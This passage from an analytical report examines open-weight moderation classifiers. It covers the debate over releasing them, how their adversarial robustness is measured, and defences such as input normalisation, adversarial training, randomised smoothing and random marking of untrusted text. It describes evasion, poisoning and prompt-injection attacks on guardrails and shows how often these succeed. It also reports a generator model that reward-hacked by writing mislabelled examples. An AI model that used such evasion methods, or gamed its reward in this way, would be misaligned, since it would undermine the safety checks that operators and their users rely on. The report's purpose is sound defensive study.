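None of the seven categories is political speech, so the average advantage of five points may be a poor guide to what a censor would gain. CoPE-B does worse than Gemma on drugs (0.76 against 0.81) and sexual content (0.81 against 0.87), and about the same on hate speech. On toxic speech it scores 0.80, against 0.65 for Gemma and 0.58 for GPT-5.4. Zentropi notes the "unique nature" of its toxicity policy, which may explain the gap, because the general models may apply ordinary ideas of toxicity where CoPE-B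 follows the policy's text. A censor's rules are often unusual too, so CoPE-B's advantage on political speech could be well above five points. It could also disappear, given CoPE's limits with other languages and with rules about false claims. A developer could measure the advantage before release by testing CoPE-B and Gemma on a set of political-speech policies.

The result also depends on the baseline. CoPE-A already averaged 0.80, so CoPE-B added only one point compared with everything public at the time. A reviewer who judged every release this way would approve a long series of small steps without considering their combined effect. Stopping the series would not have achieved much here, however, because general models have also improved. Gemma 4, which is not a safety model, beats Llama Guard 4 by 24 points on this test, partly because Meta built Llama Guard for its own categories rather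 than for other people's policies.

### The dispute over gpt-oss-safeguard

The harm that open release adds is hard to weigh against the protection it provides, because neither has been measured well. Usage figures give only a hint. Hugging Face counted 582 downloads of the text version of CoPE-B in one month of 2026, but any of those copies could have been used to protect a forum, used by a censorship office, or never used.

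Experts disagreed about this balance when OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard. *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak* (Nolan, 2025), a Fortune report, quotes David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila. He said the release would help attackers as well as defenders, by making it easier to develop ways around this classifier and similar safeguards. Attacks developed on open models sometimes also work on closed ones, so the damage might not be limited to services that use gpt-oss-safeguard.

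Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected "some kind of short-term pain" but stronger defences in the long term, as more researchers find and repair weaknesses. He also thought the model would be useful to small enterprises that could not train their own.

Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued that determined attackers succeed anyway. He said that he and his colleagues had accidentally found a method that got past the safeguards of all the major developers about 95% of the time. In his view, an open classifier is still worth having because it stops people who don't try very hard.

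Trager's point is strong for skilled attackers but weaker for unskilled ones, who can copy methods that skilled attackers have published. If open weights make such methods easier to find, and the methods then spread, the release weakens the defence that Trager values. His 95% figure also concerns the safeguards of AI developers. A spammer on a social network has to get thousands of messages through, and the platform can also limit new accounts or block links.

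Mavroudis's forecast of short-term harm followed by later benefit depends on someone using each discovered weakness to improve the model, and on operators installing the improved version. A forum that downloaded the weights in 2025 and never updated them gets only the short-term harm.

Nolan also reports that John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told VentureBeat that if the whole industry adopts OpenAI's standards, "we risk institutionalizing one particular perspective on safety". This risk requires no attacker, and it applies more directly to a fixed taxonomy like Llama Guard's than to gpt-oss-safeguard, which follows the operator's own policy. Still, when a policy leaves a word such as "demeaning" undefined, the model interprets it according to OpenAI's training. Withholding the weights would not reduce this risk, because a hosted service leaves even more of these decisions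 with the company. Having several competing open classifiers would help more.

### The analogy with security tools

Supporters of open release often point to computer security, where defenders and attackers have shared free tools for decades. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) presents the results of the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. More than 45 experts took part, and they argued that openness improves safety because outsiders can examine a system, people can fix problems locally, and different cultures can have a say in what counts as safe.

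Some benefits of open release are practical. An outsider who gets only yes-or-no answers from a hosted classifier can't calculate some standard accuracy measures, because they require the underlying scores. An operator with its own copy also avoids unexpected changes to the model by the provider.

François and colleagues describe open AI safety tools as a natural extension of the security debate. They quote the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which reported a general consensus among security experts that open tools help defenders more than adversaries, many of whom would get the tools anyway. Khan (2025), in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, applies the same history to trust and safety. When many people read the code, someone finds a flaw sooner and someone else fixes it. Khan admits that this can fail, as it did with log4j, widely used software whose few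 maintainers carried a great deal of responsibility.

Repair explains this record. When a defender uses an open tool to find a hole in a company's network, the company patches the hole, and the tool becomes less useful to an attacker. Classifiers can also be repaired. If spammers find a disguise that works, the maintainer can add examples of it to the training data. This is less reliable than a software patch, because many other disguises may still work.

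Censorship doesn't fit this pattern. When a ministry uses CoPE to find critics, the classifier is working correctly, so there is no flaw to patch. No update could make the model work for a forum's policy but not for a ministry's if the two texts are identical. The scrutiny that Khan recommends would make matters slightly worse, since the ministry would get every improvement in accuracy too. The claim that adversaries will get such tools anyway does carry over from security, but that is the substitute question again, and it needs its own evidence for classifiers.

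The Convening also excluded deliberate attacks by motivated, experienced adversaries. François and colleagues concentrated on accidental harms and on misuse by people with little skill. This scope makes sense for a meeting about developers' everyday problems, but the proceedings therefore offer little evidence about a state censor or a professional spam operation. Several of the authors also worked for organisations that release open models or tools, including Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and ROOST.

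### Whether withholding would work

The best evidence that withholding a classifier's weights can prevent harm comes from hosted services such as OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material. NTIA points out that nobody can feasibly reverse a release, so OpenAI would permanently lose control over who uses that classifier if it published the weights.

Withholding new classifiers would now have a limited effect because gpt-oss-safeguard, both versions of CoPE and Gemma are already on other people's computers. If a developer held back its next classifier, a censor would keep using the current one.

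Other developers may release what one developer withholds. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that a US ban on open weights would cede open models to China, whose companies already make most of the capable ones. He cites an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Hedlin is arguing for large government spending on American open models, and the estimate doesn't cover moderation. But general models can already follow a content policy fairly well, so a withheld classifier's lead over open alternatives might also be short.

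US policy since the NTIA study has mostly encouraged release. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) lists support for open-weight AI among its aims. The plan's text, reproduced in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, lets developers decide whether to release their models and tasks NTIA with helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

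In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models before release. The resulting framework is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the framework applies only to closed models, though sources told The Daily Signal, in *SCOOP* (2026), that it might cover open ones later. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) notes that the administration had still not published the framework by mid-October. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. When Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026)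 appeared, the government had not put Chinese open-weight companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist.

Congress may impose stricter rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous advanced models. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, is lobbying against losing that access. This debate is about powerful general models. Lawmakers are unlikely to target a classifier the size of CoPE-B, so for now its developer can decide whether to release it openly.

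### Which harms the argument reaches

The argument against release is weakest for surveillance. Ranking people by their flags doesn't require a very accurate classifier, so Gemma would put a frequent critic near the top of a list almost as reliably as CoPE-B. For repressive moderation, the argument has some force when the likely user is a small operator with unusual rules, but very little when it is a state that can buy or train its own system.

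Withholding an ordinary classifier changes little, because a spammer or propagandist who wants a score to optimize against can usually get one from a general model. The case for withholding is more plausible for classifiers that detect child sexual abuse material, because a good one is hard to replace, the possible harm is extreme, and OpenAI and Google can still use theirs to protect children by hosting them.

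Attacks that recover training data are also plausible against any classifier whose developer trained it on private messages or illegal material. The attacker needs that particular model, and having its weights makes the data easier to recover. This concern hardly applies to CoPE, because its training posts were public.

Evasion is the hardest case. A spammer testing messages against a platform's filter would do best with an exact copy of it, and neither Gemma nor GPT-5.4 is one. Keeping the weights private gives only partial protection, because attacks developed on a similar open model sometimes work on the private one too. It also deprives people hiding from a censor of a copy to practise on. How useful an exact copy is depends on how easily small changes to a message fool the classifier.

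## What adversarial robustness means and how it is measured

A classifier is adversarially robust if it keeps giving the right answer when someone deliberately changes the content to fool it. Accuracy on unaltered content is weak evidence of robustness.

### The worst allowed change

The usual measure is robust accuracy. An item counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every change that the attacker may make. For n items, where A(x) is the set of allowed versions of an item x and y is its true label,

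robust accuracy = (1/n) × sum over items of [ minimum over x′ in A(x) of correct(x′, y) ]

where correct(x′, y) is 1 if the classifier gives version x′ the label y, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a spammer can choose among ten versions of each message, and a filter catches nine of the ten. Its average accuracy over all versions is 90%, but its robust accuracy is 0, because the spammer needs only the one version that gets through.

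Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, measured this gap on 15 open models for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Most were guardrails, classifiers that check a chatbot's prompts and answers. Llama Guard 3 8B, then the most downloaded of them, missed 1 of 100 plainly unsafe prompts. With typing errors added, it missed 6 to 13, depending on the kind of error, and 9.4 on average. When the attacker could pick the most effective kind of error for each prompt, it missed 20, which gives a robust accuracy of 80% on these prompts.

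A classifier's good score on unsafe prompts can be misleading if it isn't also tested on safe ones. IBM's Granite Guardian models missed very few unsafe prompts that were misspelled or disguised, but they also flagged many safe prompts altered in the same ways. The 3.1 8B version flagged 1% of safe prompts as originally written and 10% to 27% with typing errors. Under one form of disguise it flagged 92%, apparently because it had learned to treat disguise as a sign of harm.

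A classifier can also look robust by flagging almost nothing. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) trained guardrails to give the same answer to different phrasings of a sentence. One version of the training made the models more consistent mainly by pushing their scores towards "safe", and their accuracy fell. A robustness test therefore needs to include both violating and permitted content.

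### Which changes count

Robust accuracy means little without a description of the allowed changes. For images, researchers often allow any pixel change too small to see. This limit is easy to define mathematically, but someone posting a banned picture can also make visible edits, as long as viewers can still tell what the picture shows.

*Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested visible alterations similar to ones Google had seen attackers use. The team made 22 kinds and adjusted their strength so that at most 2 of 50 sample pictures became unrecognisable to a person. It kept three kinds out of training, and gave a model credit for a picture only if the model recognised it under all three. Models trained on the other 19 kinds did well on those but improved much less on the three new ones. Training against invisible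 pixel changes made the models worse at handling visible alterations, so a classifier can become more robust in one sense and less robust in another.

Those scores are now old, but simple alterations to an image can still change a classifier's decision. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tested three commercial image-moderation services under seven transformations. In a larger test of one service, OpenAI's omni-moderation, transformations of low or moderate strength changed many decisions.

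Text has no equivalent of an invisible change, and a single added "not" can reverse a sentence. A benchmark could limit how far the altered text may differ from the original, but Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, point out that there is no easy way to choose the limit. Nobody knows how many words can change in a news story before it stops being credible. Their benchmark, BODEGA, instead gives each altered text a score:

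score = flipped × similarity of meaning × similarity of spelling

"Flipped" is 1 if the classifier changed its answer and 0 if it did not, and the similarities run from 0 to 1. This avoids a fixed limit, but a language model estimates the similarity of meaning and can be wrong. The team read 80 of the highest-scoring texts and found that 82.5% had kept their original meaning. Most of the failures came from fact-checking and rumour detection, where changing a name or number can change the whole claim.

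An adversarial change to a post must leave its correct label under the operator's policy unchanged. Even a perfect check that the meaning is the same would not guarantee this, because some rules concern tone. In an example from *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025), a language model rewrote a comment that a man "looks like a slob" to say that he "looks unkempt". The message is much the same, but a forum that bans insults might reasonably allow the second version. For a policy-following classifier, the set of allowed changes therefore depends on the policy as well as the post.

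Rewording the policy can also change a classifier's answer, so the effect of rewording needs a separate test. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) accepted a reworded policy as equivalent only if three annotators agreed that it preserved six properties, including its scope, its exceptions and how much risk it tolerated. People can check a few hundred policies this way, but hardly every altered post in a large benchmark, so most text benchmarks rely on a model to judge whether the meaning has stayed the same.

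### Evasion, false flagging, poisoning and drift

Evasion gets a violation past a classifier, while false flagging makes a classifier label permitted content as a violation, for example to get a rival's post removed. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) demonstrated false flagging on Llama Guard 3 Vision, which labelled most of the harmless images altered for the attack as unsafe.

Ordinary rewording seems to make classifiers miss unsafe text far more often than it makes them flag safe text. Pinneri and Louizos had a language model paraphrase chatbot answers and tested six open guardrails on the results. Among answers that a guardrail had labelled unsafe with high confidence, 36% to 75%, depending on the guardrail, had at least one paraphrase that flipped the label. Among answers labelled safe with high confidence, the figure was below 1%. The 36% to 75% range probably rests on few answers, since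 several of the percentages are suspiciously round. The same small language model wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the meaning.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data that a developer uses to train or repair a classifier, which can then misjudge even unaltered content. High robust accuracy does not protect against poisoning. If a maintainer retrains a shared classifier on examples sent in by users, poisoned examples could affect every operator that installs the update.

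Two versions of a classifier can also disagree without any attacker. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state. After an ordinary update to the language model, the unchanged probe performed worse at its old threshold in 110 of 156 cases. A check of how well the probe still ranked harmful content above harmless content flagged only two cases. Scores can all shift together, moving many items across a fixed threshold without changing their ranking. One of the deliberate attacks in the paper produces the same kind of shift.

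A sudden change in the number of flags is therefore weak evidence of an attack. An operator can learn more by running the old and new versions of the classifier on the same unaltered posts. If the versions disagree, evasion cannot explain the difference, because nobody changed the posts. The cause could be poisoning or ordinary retraining, and telling them apart requires examining the training data.

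### What the attacker can see

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Threat models for evading a classifier differ mainly in the attacker's access to it.

| Access | Example | What still limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only (black-box) | A user who sees whether a post stays up | Each failed attempt may cost an account |
| Answers with scores | A customer of a moderation service that returns probabilities | The provider can log and limit requests |
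| A related open model | Someone with Gemma who faces a private classifier built on it | The two models may react differently |
| The exact weights (white-box) | Someone with CoPE-B who faces a forum that runs it | The forum's policy and thresholds may be secret |

Przybyła and colleagues considered white-box access to a social network's filter unrealistic, because platforms rarely publish their models. They assumed an attacker who could see the classifier's scores and knew its general design and training data. Open weights have since made white-box attacks realistic against any operator that uses a released classifier without changing it.

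Scores help an attacker see whether a change brought the message closer to the threshold. BODEGA also counted how many versions an attacker had to try. Good attacks on short texts needed roughly 50 to 100 attempts, while those on long articles and discussion threads needed hundreds or thousands. An attacker with a private copy of the classifier needs only computing time to make those attempts.

Bassani and Sanchez's results give a rough idea of how much full access to a model's weights helps an attacker. The weakest form of an attack that used the weights got past the 15 models 44.5% of the time on average, and the strongest form did so 81% to 100% of the time. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 54 of the 100 unsafe prompts under the weakest form and all of them under the strongest, compared with 20 under the worst typing errors. Part of this difference comes from the kind of change made to the prompts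 rather than from access to the weights. Weaknesses found in an open model are sometimes present in closed models too.

### Tests of classifiers in use

Achara and Chhabra tested four commercial services, from OpenAI, Perspective, Google Cloud and Clarifai, on Wikipedia comments and 1,147 political comments from Reddit. They altered the comments by translating a sentence into German and back or by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite the text, then compared the share of comments each service flagged before and after the changes.

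Translation changed this share by at most 6.4 percentage points. Rewriting changed it by 20 to 32 points for OpenAI's service and by 5 to 13 for Clarifai's. This measure understates the problem. On the Reddit comments, the share for OpenAI's service moved by only 20 points, but the service stopped flagging 65% of the comments it had originally flagged. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. However, some of the new answers were correct, because 35 of the 300 harmful comments that the researchers checked by hand had become harmless.

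OpenAI has since replaced the model in that test with omni-moderation. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier study of hate campaigns written by language models and found omni-moderation only slightly more robust than the older model. GPT-5-mini labelled most of the data and agreed with human labels on about 88% of a sample, so small differences are hard to trust.

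Adding harmless text to a question can change a guardrail's verdict on it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested this with retrieved documents, which some chatbots add to users' questions. The documents changed between 3% and 24% of verdicts, depending on the guardrail, and Llama Guard 4 had the highest rate. When the guardrails judged chatbots' answers instead, Llama Guard 4 was the most stable of the three Llama Guard versions compared. An operator therefore can't assume that a robustness score for one task applies to another.

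There is less evidence on policy-following classifiers. *CourtGuard* (2026) tested the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard against nine types of attack. On eight of them, its recall was between 79% and 98%, while the general gpt-oss model, used as an ordinary judge, ranged from 36% to 88%. On the ninth, gpt-oss-safeguard and several other systems built on gpt-oss all scored exactly zero, which looks more like a quirk of the test data than a real weakness. These figures suggest that OpenAI's safety training helped against known attacks, but the test used a fixed set of attacks, so they are much weaker evidence about new ones.

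### Opponents who adapt

Testing a classifier against a fixed list of attacks tends to overstate its robustness, because the list contains only some of the changes an attacker could make and may miss the most damaging ones. Developers can also train on published attacks, which improves the score without necessarily making the classifier more robust to other attacks.

In tests by Bassani and Sanchez, one published attack seemed to have no effect on the Granite Guardian models. When they reworded the attack but kept its logic, the share of unsafe prompts that Granite Guardian 3.1 8B missed rose from 2% to 52%.

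*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten open guardrails on public test prompts and on 145 new ones. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B dropped by only 6.5 points, but it started at 56.2%.

Much of Qwen3Guard's drop may have other causes. The 1,300 public prompts included 500 harmless conversations, while only 10 of the 145 new prompts were harmless. A classifier that never flagged anything would score at least 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. Young also wrote the new prompts himself, and some are debatable. For example, many operators would allow a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering.

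*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is a test that adapts to the moderator being tested. It starts from 5,002 posts that passed moderation on Chinese platforms and that users later reported. A language model rewrites groups of similar posts, revising its approach over 12 rounds based on which rewrites the moderator catches. A rewrite succeeds only if the moderator misses it and another model judges that readers could still recognise the harmful intent.

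Seven leading general models, used as moderators, missed 80.3% of the final rewrites on average. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each missed about 73%. Small open models missed 91.2%, and training them on real moderation data barely helped. Qwen3-4B's miss rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1%, while two other models got slightly worse.

These rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, because every post in the set had already evaded a moderation system. They also depend on which model does the rewriting. An adaptive test can't prove that a classifier is robust, since a better attacker might succeed more often. For text, the test can also overstate the attacker's success if some of the rewrites counted as successful have lost their harmful meaning.

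### Spammers and dissidents

A spammer disguises an advertisement so that a filter misses it but customers understand it, and a dissident may disguise a call to protest to get it past a censor and reach other critics. Robust accuracy counts both misses as errors, because the operator's policy determines the correct label, and a ministry's policy labels the call to protest as a violation. A more robust classifier therefore blocks more of both.

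One way to separate them would be to measure robustness by topic. In Jian and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 missed 47% of abusive posts but 98% of gambling and fraud posts, so robustness can differ a lot between topics. A developer could calculate

gap = robust accuracy on scams − robust accuracy on coded political speech

and aim for a large one. With 85% on scams and 40% on political speech, the gap would be 45 points, and a platform could stop most scammers with a model that most careful dissidents could still evade.

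Such a gap is plausible today because robustness transfers poorly, as Stimberg and colleagues found when they tested new image alterations. But it would depend on the classifier being bad at reading disguised language in general, which researchers are trying to fix. A ministry with the model's weights could also train it on political examples or list known code words in its policy.

Separating dissidents from spammers by type of disguise works less well. A filter might correct misspellings but fail to interpret metaphors, and Llama Guard 3 8B missed 32% of veiled prompts but at most 20% of misspelled ones. This would help dissidents if they relied on metaphor and spammers did not. But the posts that Jian and colleagues collected use both coded expressions and altered characters, and dissidents can misspell words too.

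The size of the audience is a more promising basis. Spam has to make sense to strangers and usually pays only in bulk, whereas a small group can agree on a private code. *EvoHarmBench* measures part of this, because it searches for rewriting strategies that work across many similar posts and keep them readable. A classifier that did well on that test but badly on private codes would hinder spammers more than a small circle of dissidents. However, it would also miss a small circle of drug dealers and catch a protest movement that has to send many similar, understandable messages to the public.

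Testing a classifier on disguised but permitted posts can show whether it detects the content behind a disguise or just flags the disguise. Granite Guardian's behaviour on safe prompts suggests that it flags the disguise. A model like that could flag people for writing in code even when what they wrote is permitted. Reducing these false flags protects people who follow the rules, although it also saves a censor some work.

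No measure based only on a classifier's answers can separate the two uses completely. "The tea party starts at eight by the bridge" could be an invitation to a protest or to a drug sale. If the text and the policy are the same, the classifier has no basis for treating the two messages differently. A developer can still measure the gap for particular topics, but the test would need a labelled collection of coded political speech, which would also be excellent training data for a censor.

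## Making a classifier harder to fool when its weights are public

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned exactly how it worked. Only the key had to be secret, and it had to be easy to change. Modern encryption meets this standard. Anyone can read the specifications, and the owner of a stolen key can replace it.

A classifier has no obvious counterpart to a cipher's secret key. Its weights determine its answers, so publishing them gives an attacker everything except the operator's policy and settings. The operator also can't easily replace the weights after each attack. A defence for an open classifier therefore has to work even when the attacker has the weights, or rely on a secret that the operator adds.

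Using a bigger model does not by itself make a classifier harder to fool. Przybyła and colleagues found that attacks were up to 27% more successful against classifiers built on Google's Gemma than against those built on BERT, a much smaller and older language model.

### Cleaning up the input

The simplest defence is input normalisation, which converts a post to a standard form before the classifier reads it. The software might replace look-alike characters from other alphabets with ordinary letters and delete invisible characters. If N is this clean-up step and f is the classifier, the operator runs f(N(x)) on a post x, and for any altered version x′,

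if N(x′) = N(x), then f(N(x′)) = f(N(x)).

Two versions of a text that become identical after cleaning always get the same answer, whatever the weights are. Publishing the cleaning step, N, does not weaken this guarantee, but it lets an attacker see which changes N does not remove.

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested a clean-up step that required no retraining of their small Polish safety classifier. Six kinds of character-level alteration to 520 harmful prompts changed 8.7% of the classifier's predictions, and the clean-up cut this to 3.0%. It also raised the average F1 across categories from 0.405 to 0.473, compared with 0.496 on unaltered text. But the researchers wrote both the alterations and the code that reversed them, so, as they acknowledge, the test does not cover an attacker who adapts.

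Too much cleaning damages ordinary text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) studied detectors of AI-written text, which can be targeted with similar disguises. Cleaning with a short, hand-picked list of look-alike characters altered 3% of clean documents, while using the full list in the Unicode standard altered 15%. The full list also caused four of nine detectors to mislabel human writing as AI-written more often, and the short list did so for none. An operator with users in several languages has to be especially careful, because a rule that turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones would garble a post in Russian.

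Normalisation takes very little computing time, but it should happen only when the classifier is in use. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), also about AI-text detectors, found that normalising the training data as well removed the disguised examples that the model would otherwise have learned from.

### Training on altered examples

Adversarial training uses such examples deliberately. The developer alters training items, keeps their correct labels and trains the classifier on them. Ideally, training would minimise

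average over items of [ maximum over x′ in A(x) of loss(f(x′), y) ]

where A(x) is again the set of allowed versions of x, y is the true label, and the loss is large when the classifier is wrong. Nobody can search every possible paraphrase of a post, so in practice developers train on the worst versions they can find.

The benefit of training on altered text varies a lot between datasets. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) describes training two toxicity classifiers on three unaltered examples for every altered one. On the ToxiGen dataset, their accuracy on altered text rose by 45 and 59 percentage points. On Jigsaw, another toxicity dataset, the same training lowered their accuracy on unaltered text by 6 and 11 points. For one classifier, this more than doubled the error rate on unaltered text, from about 5% to 11%. On Jigsaw, switching off two of the network's attention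 heads, components that relate words to one another, protected the classifiers at least as well and lowered accuracy on unaltered text by less than one point.

Developers can also automate the search for hard examples. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, describe how a team at Apple did this:

1. The team trains a small classifier with 300 million parameters and measures its loss on each training example.
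2. It discards the 20% of examples with the highest loss, which are probably mislabelled or atypical, and keeps those of the rest with above-average loss.
3. It trains a larger language model on these hard examples and has it write 10,000 new ones.
4. It trains the small classifier again on the new examples.

F1 rose by 2 to 3.5 points on three benchmarks but fell by 11 points on a fourth, ToxicChat. The classifier's ranking of ToxicChat prompts improved, so a different threshold might recover some of the loss. In a variant, the team rewarded the larger model for examples that the classifier got wrong. The larger model learned to earn the reward by writing unsafe text where it should have written safe text and vice versa, which made the labels wrong. A manual check revealed the problem, and a developer who skipped it would have trained the classifier on mislabeled examples.

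Adversarial training changes the weights themselves, so its gains survive publication. But an attacker with those weights can search for whatever the training missed, and the developer cannot know how much that is. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a good test result for this kind of defence shows only that one particular attack failed. Stronger attackers later broke many defences that had looked successful.

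### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues analyse, gives a mathematical guarantee. The operator makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

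R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a fraction p of the area to its left. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1.

The guarantee works because a small change to the image shifts its noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new sets of copies largely overlap. With only two classes, a change of size d leaves the top class with a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). For d = 0.5 in the example, this is Φ(0.28), or 61%, so the top class still wins. At d = 0.64 the bound falls to 50%, and a larger change could reverse the result.

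A change of 0.64 could alter one pixel by 163 of the usual 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by about 5 levels each. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it would alter each colour value by less than half a level. The bound therefore covers changes nobody would see, but visible edits like those tested by Stimberg and colleagues can easily exceed it.

Within that limit, the guarantee still holds in full when the weights are public, because the theorem assumes nothing about the classifier or what the attacker knows. But the guarantee is only that the answer will stay the same, not that it is right, so a banned picture that the classifier misses can also have a certificate.

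Noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of object, accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds of computing to certify one picture. At that speed, a platform with 1,000,000 new pictures a day would need about 1,270 chips running around the clock. Chips are faster now, and an operator that doesn't need a certificate can take a vote among 100 copies. The smaller vote took 0.15 seconds per picture, so the same platform would need two chips.

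### Why paraphrase is harder to certify

Words don't have brightness levels as pixels do, so smoothing for text needs another kind of noise. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes words at random, classifies the shortened versions and takes a vote. It certifies how many words an attacker can insert, delete or replace without changing the answer.

On a dataset of unreliable news with about 270 words per article, the strongest version certified that its classification would withstand 10.7 edits on average, or 4% of the words. Accuracy fell from 99.2% without smoothing to 95.1%. Classifying each article took 1,000 runs of the classifier, and computing the certificate took another 4,000, whereas CoPE needs one run per post.

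The number of edits is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A paraphrase can replace half the words of an article and keep its message, but that is far more edits than the certificate covers. Adding "not" is a single edit, so a certificate for ten edits guarantees that the classifier gives the same answer even where the answer should change. *CluCERT* (2025) takes more account of meaning by masking random words and replacing them with similar ones, but it is also designed for changes to a small number of words.

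The deletions are also drastic. Huang and colleagues trained the strongest version on articles missing 70% to 99% of their words. The remaining words may be enough to recognise unreliable news, since clues can appear throughout an article. Such heavy deletion suits a policy-following classifier much less well, because one word in a short post may decide whether it breaks the retirement forum's rule on insults.

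### Posts that address the classifier

Classifiers that work from a written policy have a specific weakness, which is that a post can contain instructions addressed to the classifier. The classifier reads these alongside the operator's policy and, because it has learned to follow written instructions, may follow them where a human moderator would ignore them. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for such classifiers, includes a test of this.

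OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard has the most relevant published scores for that model. OpenAI trained the model to prioritize the system message over the developer's message, and the developer's message over the user's. In the tests, these messages conflict. For example, the user's message demands a phrase that the system message forbids. The table shows the share of tests passed by each gpt-oss-safeguard model and by the general gpt-oss model it came from.

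| Test | gpt-oss, 120B | Safeguard, 120B | gpt-oss, 20B | Safeguard, 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting a hijacking attempt | 78% | 73% | 64% | 51% |
| Withholding a phrase the system message forbids | 91% | 81% | 79% | 64% |
| Withholding a phrase the developer's message forbids | 91% | 79% | 66% | 44% |
| Protecting a password in the system message | 97% | 100% | 95% | 93% |

OpenAI ran these tests in ordinary chat, a use it advises against, so they don't measure how often a post misleads the model while it is applying a policy. The results are still a warning, because when the model moderates, it has to prioritize the policy in the system message over the post in the user's message. Training for moderation seems to have weakened this ability in most of the tests, and OpenAI doesn't know why.

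*PIArena* (2026) divides the defences into prevention, which keeps the model on its task despite planted instructions, and detection, which looks for those instructions. One preventive defence is to mark untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the operator's instructions. According to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), marking cut the success rate of planted instructions from over 50% to below 2% in the original tests, but an attacker who knows a fixed mark can imitate it. An open-source moderation tool with a fixed mark would publish that mark along with its code.

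The operator can avoid this by choosing a new random mark for every post. *Robustness via Referencing* (2025) uses tags chosen at run time in a related defence for chatbots, and an attacker can match them only by luck. With a million equally likely marks, the chance of a correct guess is one in a million. This gives the classifier something close to Kerckhoffs's key, since the code can be public and the secret lasts for one post. It only prevents forgery of the mark, so the defence still depends on the model following the rule that marked text contains no instructions.

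A detector that looks for instructions will miss a post that only makes a false claim, such as that an insult is a quotation from a novel. If the moderation policy allows quotations, the classifier has to consider that claim, but it usually can't check it. False claims don't always work, though. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites an experiment in which planted comments saying that code had passed an audit had no significant effect on eight code-reviewing models. A detector can also wrongly flag posts on a forum where people discuss chatbot prompts.

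These success rates probably overstate the protection. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that existing defences performed worse than first reported when tests included attackers who adapt and checked whether the model remained useful.

Restricting the classifier's output limits the damage from fooling it. Young found two open guardrails that could be led to write harmful text instead of a verdict. A classifier that can return only 0 or 1 can't do this, though its answer may still be wrong.

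### Private layers over a public model

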